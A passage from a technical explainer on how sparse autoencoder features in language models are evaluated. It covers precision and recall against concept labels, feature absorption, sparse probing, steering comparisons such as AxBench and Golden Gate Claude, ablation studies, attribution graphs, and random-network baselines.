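Precision also depends on how common the category is in the test set. If half the passages mentioned dogs, the same feature would have a precision of about 97 percent, because far fewer passages without dogs could activate it. Its recall would still be 20 percent. Many test sets are balanced this way, so they can make a feature look more reliable than it would be on ordinary text.

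Precision and recall swap when the test is how well a label predicts a feature's activity, rather than how well the feature detects a concept. The "don't stop" feature detects the word "stop" with good precision but poor recall, because it misses most other uses of the word. The label "the word *stop*" was too broad for this feature, so it predicts the feature's activity with good recall but poor precision.

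In all of these figures, a feature is active whenever its activation is above zero. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC. This is the probability that a random member of the category has a higher activation than a random non-member, and it is 0.5 for random guessing.

### Concepts as sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalize this comparison in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, and distinguish three ways the two sets can match.

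A feature *detects* a concept if it is active on every member. This requires perfect recall but no minimum precision, so a feature that is always active detects every concept. A feature *separates* a concept if it is also inactive on every non-member in the data. The error is the share of the data where the feature is inactive on a member or active on a non-member, which is 8.5 percent for the dog feature. To *approximate* a concept, a feature must match it across the whole space of possible activation vectors, including regions with no data. A feature could separate dogs from everything else in a test set without wolves and still respond to wolves.

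Defining concepts as sets makes mismatches easy to count, but it merges any two concepts that have the same members in the data. In the experiment with ripe red apples and unripe green ones, "ripe" and "red" would be a single concept.

In an SAE with a ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. A single feature can therefore separate a category only if one flat boundary can put all the members on one side and everything else on the other. A category surrounded by other examples needs several boundaries. Zhang and colleagues get these by combining features and counting an input as a member only if all the features are active. No such combination works if non-members lie between members, as they might if the category followed a curve.

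In an artificial example where other points surrounded the target cluster, the $F_1$ score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven, in the best of ten training runs. On photographs, combining five features raised the score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. A feature that looks polysemantic by itself can therefore provide one of the boundaries needed to separate a category from the rest. TopK SAEs needed such combinations less often, because whether a TopK feature is active already depends on how strong the other features' activations are.

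### Tests against human annotations

Requiring several features to be active at once improves precision but can only lower recall. The dog feature's problem is low recall, so it would do better in a group where *any* active feature counts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used such groups in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* to test SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

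One of their test sets contained bird photographs in which people had marked attributes such as belly pattern. For each attribute, the team found the single feature with the best $F_1$ score. They also built groups of up to three features, choosing each new one for the cases that the group still missed. These groups consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. A wider SAE has more chances of a lucky match, so the team subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even the best groups scored well below a linear probe trained on the same image embeddings, so the embeddings contained information about the attributes that no small group of features captured.

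A feature could also match "spotted breast" because it responds to something else that spotted birds have in common. To check, the team used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast. The change should switch on features matched to the new attribute and switch off those matched to the old one. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to these edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Some of the better matches in the wider SAEs were probably with correlated properties. The team recommends moderate widths, though probably no single width is right for every concept.

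Makelov and colleagues used a different standard of comparison, a dictionary built with knowledge of the right concepts. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that the model represents the recipient's name, the repeated name, and the order in which the two appear. In the dictionary, the vector for "the recipient is Mary" was the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Each of these supervised features has an $F_1$ score of 1 by construction.

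Many SAE features had an $F_1$ score above 0.8 for some simple description in terms of names and positions. The team then tried changing one attribute, such as the recipient, by removing one SAE feature from the activations and adding another. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the team chose the best features for each edit instead of those with the highest $F_1$ scores. However, these SAEs were trained only on sentences of this type, and standard SAEs trained on general web text did much worse. The sentences also all followed a template, and few real concepts have such a well-understood list of attributes.

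### Why features miss members of their category

A feature often has low recall because other features cover the rest of its category. One cause is feature splitting, as with the San Francisco features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L". Each misses part of the category, but together they cover it, so a split like this does little harm once a researcher knows about it.

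Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples. Another SAE for the same model had a feature for words that start with S, with an $F_1$ score of 0.81. That feature did not activate on "short", which activated a feature for that specific word instead.

As with "Lily", the sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular vectors of length 1, and its activation vector for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE could learn each vector as a separate feature, or its "short" feature could point along the sum and represent both.

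| Features learned | Active on "short" | Squared error | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" separately | Two | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| "Starts with S", and "short" with the S direction included | One | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

Either penalty is lower for the second solution whenever "short" appears, and no higher on other words. Splitting can reduce the penalty in the same way, because a feature for algebra that already includes the direction for mathematics can replace two active features with one. If specific features cover the whole category, the general feature becomes unnecessary. If they cover only the more common cases, the general feature remains for the others.

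Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy setting with four known features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE latent for the first did not activate if the second was present. The toy features were linear and sparse, and the SAE had enough latents to represent all of them, so absorption can occur even when the usual assumptions hold.

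In Gemma, the "short" feature's direction was only slightly similar to that of a linear probe for "starts with S". But the feature was about five times as active on "short" as the main S feature would normally be, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. This effect disappeared when the team removed the S direction from the feature before ablating it. The model therefore represented "short" as starting with S, even though the main S feature was inactive.

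The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. A later version of the measure, described in *Feature Hedging* (2025), also counts cases where the general feature is active but weaker than it should be.

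Changing the sparsity changes which errors the features make. The first-letter features had high precision and low recall, like the dog feature, when few features were active per token. Precision was low and recall was high when many were active, and none of the features matched the linear probe.

Zhang and colleagues question whether absorption consists of a specific category taking over part of a general one. In one SAE they examined, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with that letter. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but it also responded to "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Across the SAEs they studied, nearly all absorbing features overlapped only partly with the general feature, and about half of the tokens that activated them started with other letters. If they are right, the example with "short" is unusually tidy, and most absorption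 happens between features that overlap for less obvious reasons.

They also doubt that the general features represent first letters. Only 5 percent of the features they matched to letters picked out roughly the right tokens. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so a better description might be "a *b* near the start". A rule written to describe this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an $F_1$ score of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

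### Sparse probing

First letters are easy to check, but people rarely need an SAE to identify them. Sparse probing extends the test to more useful categories. A researcher chooses the $k$ features that best distinguish members of a category from non-members and trains a simple classifier on those features alone. Setting $k = 1$ tests whether a single feature is enough to distinguish them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of this kind, using 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising the names of basketball players, front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They compared SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 features from Gemma 2 9B, with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

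To compare the methods fairly, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in these conditions, since a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit.

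SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature achieved an AUC of 0.99 on the English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The study also shows how much the results depend on the baseline. SAE probes beat the other methods on 2.2 percent of the datasets when both used only the last token of each text. On a sample of 60 datasets, letting only the SAE probes use every token raised their win rate to 19.6 percent. The rate fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines also had a good way to use every token.

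Some individual features were still informative. One identified Italian places and people with an AUC of 0.989, although its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". But the best feature for headlines from the Obama administration responded to strings of numbers, so its AUC of 0.78 must come from some accidental property of the dataset.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, includes sparse probing among its measures of SAE quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how reliable these scores are. On one published SAE, the best single feature for each task was right 76 percent of the time on average over 113 datasets, and the best five together were right 80 percent of the time. For single features, a difference of less than half a percentage point between two SAEs was enough to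 be meaningful on this test, but the difference had to be about 3.5 points on SAEBench's original version, which used five datasets. When he compared four similar SAE designs on the original single-feature test, each of three training runs produced a different winner. Sparse probing can reveal large differences between SAEs, but many published improvements are small.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar result on a safety problem. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike those in training. Probes on SAE features did worse than plain linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

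These results count against using a few SAE features as detectors. The SAE often spreads a category over many features or leaves part of it out of the reconstruction. The results don't show that the model lacks the concepts, since the linear probes found them in the same activations.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In probing, the researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples of it. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because its features carry less information than the activations they reconstruct. But an SAE also produces a long list of candidate concepts, so researchers can use it to look for ones nobody has thought of, which they can't do with a linear probe.

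One of their examples is a method for generating hypotheses from text. Given thousands of news headlines and the number of readers each attracted, the method finds the SAE features that best predict readership, and a language model labels them. Features from such data include "protests or actions of dissent" and "how to" questions. Another example is research that traces which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry.

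Low recall matters much less for this purpose. A dog feature that misses 80 percent of dogs could still lead a researcher to suspect that dogs make headlines popular. The researcher could then check every headline for dogs directly, without using the feature. Claiming that the feature represents dogs in general would still be wrong.

There is less evidence that SAEs are *better* at discovery, because a fair comparison is harder to set up. Kantamneni and colleagues describe one discovery that seemed to favour SAEs. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, an SAE feature that responds mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, and the ChatGPT texts turned out to end with a full stop more often. But when the team ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe was also most active on punctuation. They grant that SAEs have an advantage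 here, since an SAE can separate several independent reasons for the same prediction, while a probe provides one broad direction.

### Categories within categories

Many concepts form hierarchies, as when a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) studies such concepts as directions. With SAE features, a researcher can instead compare sets of features. If the features follow the hierarchy, those for a general category should also be active on its members.

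Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested this with classes of animals in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of individual attention heads, using only sentences that imply a class without naming it. They then gave the model the class name and compared the 32 features most active for that name with the 32 that appeared most often for the sentences. The two lists shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

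The overlap suggests that the model processes the word "bird" and a description of a bird in similar ways. But some of the shared features may represent animals in general, or short factual descriptions, and these would also appear for the wrong class. The team's classification test, which assigned each sentence to the class whose name had the most similar SAE features, is more informative on this point. In Llama 3 8B, the best of the model's many attention heads classified 92 percent of the animal sentences correctly. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the best head classified only 27 percent correctly, with six classes to choose from.

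Features can be similar without being nested. Zhang and colleagues tested nesting with word beginnings, where the hierarchy is exact because every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each beginning, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the matching tokens. Of 58,104 pairs that should have been nested, only 0.8 percent had one feature's tokens strictly inside the other's. In 39 percent, they chose the same feature for both beginnings. Others were nested in the wrong place, such as "tw", which fell under the feature for "w" rather than the one for "t". Categories based on meaning had similar problems, with the features for weekdays lying outside the one for time.

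The team had more success when they took the hierarchy from the SAE's own features. For each feature, they looked for the most selective other feature that covered at least 70 percent of its tokens. When that broader feature was fairly specific, the pair formed a sensible hierarchy 70 percent of the time, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. But in 87 percent of the cases where they found a broader feature, it was too general for this result to apply.

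Nesting can also appear where the data has no hierarchy. In an artificial dataset of overlapping clusters, Zhang and colleagues found that the features for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 percent of their outer neighbours, while the features for outer clusters covered 70 to 73 percent of their inner neighbours. No cluster was a subcategory of another, and the inner ones looked more general only because of their position.

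## Changing a feature to see what the model does

A feature can match a category well without the model using it, so researchers also change the feature's activation while keeping the text the same. Any change in the output must then come from the intervention.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

The usual interventions edit the activation vector $x$ at one layer and let the later layers run normally. The simplest is to add some of the feature's direction $d_i$:

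$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the feature's highest recorded activation, and the researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. *Clamping* instead fixes the feature's activation at a value $c$, whatever it was before:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

Ablation is clamping with $c = 0$:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Templeton and colleagues split $x$ into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, change one feature's activation in the reconstruction, and add the error back. The result differs from $x$ only in that feature's contribution. Leaving out the error would change much more than the feature, since using the reconstruction alone degrades the model's predictions.

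In the earlier example of shrinkage, the vector was $(2, 0.3)$, and the SAE gave a feature with direction $(1, 0)$ an activation of 1.5 instead of its true strength of 2. Clamping this feature to 10 gives $(10.5, 0.3)$, and adding 10 gives $(12, 0.3)$. Ablating it gives $(0.5, 0.3)$, which leaves a quarter of the feature in place. The model may therefore still use a concept even if ablating its feature has little effect, because the SAE may have underestimated the feature's strength, or another feature may carry the same information, as the "short" feature did for "starts with S".

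Steering tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model's behaviour on a given text depends on the feature, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In the best-known example of steering, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation at every token. The public could talk to this version of the model for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not added an instruction to the prompt or retrained the model.

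The demonstration is good evidence that the feature's direction is related to the bridge. The label came from text that activates the feature, but the effects of changing the feature also matched the label in conversations about other subjects.

The code-error feature's effects matched its label in more detail. When the team clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum on correct code, the model produced a false error message. Clamping a feature to a negative value subtracts its direction. At −5 times its maximum, given code with a misspelled variable, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly.

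These experiments provide less evidence about what the features do in ordinary use, because Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values outside the range they had observed. They suspect they needed such values because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, while steering changes only one. When they clamped a feature to around 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

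*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the typical passage where the bridge feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. A reply gives the usual defence that strong activations matter more. Both points are reasonable. Steering the feature at 10 times its maximum shows what the direction does when it dominates, but testing whether the model relies on the feature to discuss the bridge would require ablating it.

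The demonstration also doesn't show that finding such a direction requires an SAE. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered well and compared them with directions computed from one or two examples of text with and without the concept. The simpler directions worked about as well in two cases and weren't useful in the other five. The team tuned the strengths by hand and expected simpler methods to do better with more examples. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to repeat the demonstration with a different landmark on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked less well than putting an instruction in the system prompt.

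### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *AxBench*. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia. They tested whether each method could make the model include a concept in its answers to ten ordinary instructions. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to score the method.

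A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a model gets no credit for only repeating the word "bridge".

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Another baseline, difference in means, steers with the average activation on text that contains the concept minus the average on text that doesn't. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than full fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the four layers and also shows how well each method detected the concepts in text.

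| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Steering with SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting, and also scored lower than difference in means. The table also shows that how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them much better at detection but slightly worse at steering.

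Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. A feature with the wrong label may score zero even if its effect is consistent. The comparison with prompting matters more for practical use than for interpretation. These models learned to follow instructions during training, so a prompt can outperform a feature that represents the concept accurately.

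### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. They distinguish *input features*, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly make certain tokens more likely. To find output features, they strongly amplify each feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the model is to produce one of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. This output score needs only one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

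One feature in Gemma activated on the word "primary" but had an output score close to zero. Steering with it had no visible effect until the strength was so high that the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an output score of 0.81 and promoted the word "hair", although the tokens that activated it most were not hair words. At a suitable strength, it produced fluent text about a girl with messy hair. In a random sample from every layer, few features scored high on both detecting and producing the same tokens. Input features, which detect tokens, were common in early layers, and output features, which produce them, were common in late ones.

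Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE part of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
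| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selecting features closes much of the gap to LoRA, but prompting still scores far higher. Selection explains only part of the improvement, because scores rose before the team had removed any features. At layer 31, that earlier rise makes up about three-quarters of the total increase. Arad and colleagues suggest it occurred because the repeat used different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. The comparison also favours the selected features, since their average leaves out the concepts whose features failed the test, while the LoRA and prompting scores include all 500 concepts.

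Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. They also filtered the features by output score, but removing this filter made little difference. So a good match with a human category was a fairly good guide to what these features caused. However, many of the tags were simple topics such as baseball, and prompting did better on them too.

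A good label is less useful for choosing between SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested whether those whose labels predicted activations more accurately were also better at steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with better labels also steered better in roughly 65 percent of pairs. The team then selected the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. These steered about 50 percent better than features with high output scores, but with them, the correlation between label quality and steering disappeared.

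Steering with one feature can also fail because the SAE has split the concept across several features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered with many features at once in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. Some random selections from a wider pool of candidates worked better than the features with the highest scores. Adding features with directions similar to the top candidates' improved control over sentiment by 0.6 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model and scoring method.

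### Removing features for single tokens

Most of this evidence comes from strengthening features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a large ablation test on single-token features. Each of these features responds to one word and its variants, so the right label is rarely in doubt. They identified the features by looking for directions that closely matched the embedding of one token and no other. They ablated each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and measured the change in the model's output score for that token. As a control, they ablated random other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

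The single-token features lowered their own token's score significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. Any direction resembling a token's embedding might contribute to that token's score, so the team also compared single-token features with other features that resembled an embedding equally closely. The difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

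That count refers to layers, though, and many individual features had little effect. Ablation changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58 percent of features for numbers, 38 percent of those for function words such as "the", and only 13 percent of those for ordinary nouns. The results also differed greatly between SAEs. All 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B had significant effects, compared with 9 of 26 for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 3 1B.

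The effect of ablating a feature depends on the depth of its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score about 13 times as much as removing them in the first quarter. Early ablations caused about 7 times as much total disruption in later layers as late ablations did, partly because more layers come after them.

The effect of ablating a feature also depends on the family of SAE. Cho and colleagues ablated a feature and then applied the output matrix directly to the same layer, which gives a provisional ranking of the next tokens. With SAEs from LlamaScope, a published set for Llama models, the target token stayed within twice its original rank for 96 to 98 percent of features, apparently because other features supplied the same information. The figure was usually between 62 and 71 percent for Gemma Scope and about 68 percent for BatchTopK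 SAEs.

The LlamaScope SAEs belong to different models, so differences between the models could explain that gap. Comparisons within one model are safer. For 627 pairs of features that represented the same token on the same Gemma model, ablating the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more than ablating the Gemma Scope feature. The activation function alone doesn't seem to explain this difference. In a controlled comparison of 142 features, JumpReLU features had slightly larger effects than TopK ones, the opposite of what the first comparison would suggest. Cho and colleagues conclude that other details of training must matter. An ablation result therefore depends partly on the SAE, even for a feature that represents a single word.

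### Side effects on other concepts

AxBench measures whether steering produces the intended concept, but not whether it changes anything else. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) tested for such side effects with artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and domain. One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is active, present, positive and about science. They trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

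The usual correlational measures looked good, since most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. The team then clamped the most influential feature for each concept to five times its maximum. Probes on the last layer measured how this changed the log-probability of every concept. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in concept $j$ after steering the feature for concept $i$, the feature's selectivity is

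$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|},$$

where the sum covers only unrelated concepts. For a "past tense" feature, it includes positive sentiment but not present tense.

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one of the twelve conditions. At 0.3, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. That total is spread over seven to nine unrelated values, so each side effect was on average a little under half as large as the intended effect. This is still far from independent control, even though the probes detected each concept without confusing it with the others, so the model did represent the concepts separately.

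When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each feature separately, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93. So the features hardly interfered with each other's effects, but each one affected several concepts. They conclude that two features with separate directions can still have overlapping functions. Their evidence covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, and the side effects might be smaller at normal activation levels.

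### When steering changes only a word

A successful intervention shows that a feature affects behaviour, but it can leave unclear what the feature represents. Language models trained to reason at length often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes a search for features that make a reasoning model more or less likely to write this word, and steering experiments that test how those features affect its reasoning. If strengthening one of them made a model reconsider its answers more often, that result could still leave unclear whether the feature represents hesitation, even though "hesitation" would be a natural label for it.

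*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out a simpler explanation. The feature may only make the word "wait" more likely. Once the model writes "wait", the word becomes part of the text it continues, and in the training data people often reconsider after writing "wait". Steering would then produce real reconsideration even if the feature represented only the word.

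In principle, one can separate the two explanations by strengthening the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait". If the model still reconsiders more often, the feature does more than promote the word. One can also insert "wait" without strengthening the feature and see whether this has the same effect.

Features unrelated to reasoning can have the same problem. A feature that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely would also fill a conversation with mentions of the bridge, since each mention makes further mentions more natural. AxBench can give such a feature the maximum score as long as the answers are fluent and follow the instructions. Selecting features by output score could make the problem worse, because the score is higher for features that promote specific tokens.

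### Tracing a feature between input and output

Steering tests what a feature affects, while labelling describes what activates it. A feature circuit shows both, tracing which earlier features activate a given feature on a particular text and which later features and outputs it affects. Feature circuits are especially useful in the middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found that features tended to score low both as detectors and as producers of tokens.

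Testing every connection by ablation would take too long, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Let $y$ be the quantity of interest, such as the model's score for the right answer. The estimated contribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}.$$

If the feature's activation is 4 and raising it by a small amount increases $y$ by half that amount, its contribution is 2, so ablating it should lower $y$ by about 2. The estimate would be exact if $y$ changed linearly with the activation. Replacing $y$ with the activation of a later feature gives the strength of the connection between the two features. An *attribution graph* has the active features as its nodes and these connections as its edges.

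Suppose a model correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph might show a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which raises the score of "Austin". A researcher can test this by intervening on the model. Ablating the "Dallas" feature should weaken the "Texas" feature, and ablating the "Texas" feature should lower the score of "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature at a normal strength should change the answer to "Sacramento". If all these predictions hold, it is much harder to argue that the "Texas" feature merely promotes the word "Texas", because the model never had to write that word.

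Templeton and colleagues compared the gradient estimates with real ablations on two prompts and found a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was only 0.12, so the most active features on a text are often not the ones that matter most for the answer. The estimates can fail where the model's response is far from linear. For example, when an attention head already gives one token almost all of its attention, a small change to a feature may have no effect, while removing the feature could redirect the head.

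A graph also includes only features that the SAEs have found, so it may miss any part of the path from input to output that runs through the reconstruction error. Absorption can leave out a general feature too.

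## Controls: random baselines and repeated training

An SAE feature can have an accurate label, match a category and steer the model, and still reveal little about what the model learned, because the method might find such features in any network. To rule this out, researchers use controls in which they run the same method on a network that has learned nothing, or with part of the method disabled, and compare the results.

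In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty tests on pure noise comes out positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where an interpretability method explains a network known to contain no relevant mechanism, and lists examples for probes, SAEs and causal methods.

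Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, were an early case. In 2018, Adebayo and others tested them by randomising the network's weights and by training it on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods for making these maps fully passed. Most gave similar maps for a properly trained network and one trained on random labels.

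### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. In two versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance; one version kept the trained embeddings and the other randomised those too. A third version used the models' initial weights, from before training.

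The team trained SAEs on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A language model labelled the features, then used each label to judge whether tokens in new passages were marked correctly. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

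A random network can have features with accurate labels because it preserves structure that is already in the text. Suppose each embedding is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may recover it from either vector. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in toy experiments, random MLPs with a ReLU preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

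One defense of SAEs is that they describe random networks correctly. Features from the random 6.9-billion-parameter models responded to single words such as "papers", "trainers" and "tasks". A random network does distinguish these words, so "the word *papers*" is a true description of such a feature. The mistake would be to treat the accurate label as evidence of something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues also found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate labels. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. The average scores don't show this difference. The control therefore casts the most doubt on claims about single-word features. It casts little doubt on Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, because nothing in a random network would produce similar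 vectors for the bridge's names in different languages, let alone for pictures of it.

Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. In text, a rare word often has a specific meaning, so sparse structure in the input already resembles a list of concepts. A chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### A significance test against random networks

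Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher computes a score for the trained network, $T_{\text{obs}}$, then applies the same method to $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks scoring at least } T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if none of them scores that high.

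In the test on probes, a linear probe on any layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, but so can the random copies, because a word's identity survives a pass through random layers and is often enough to infer its part of speech.

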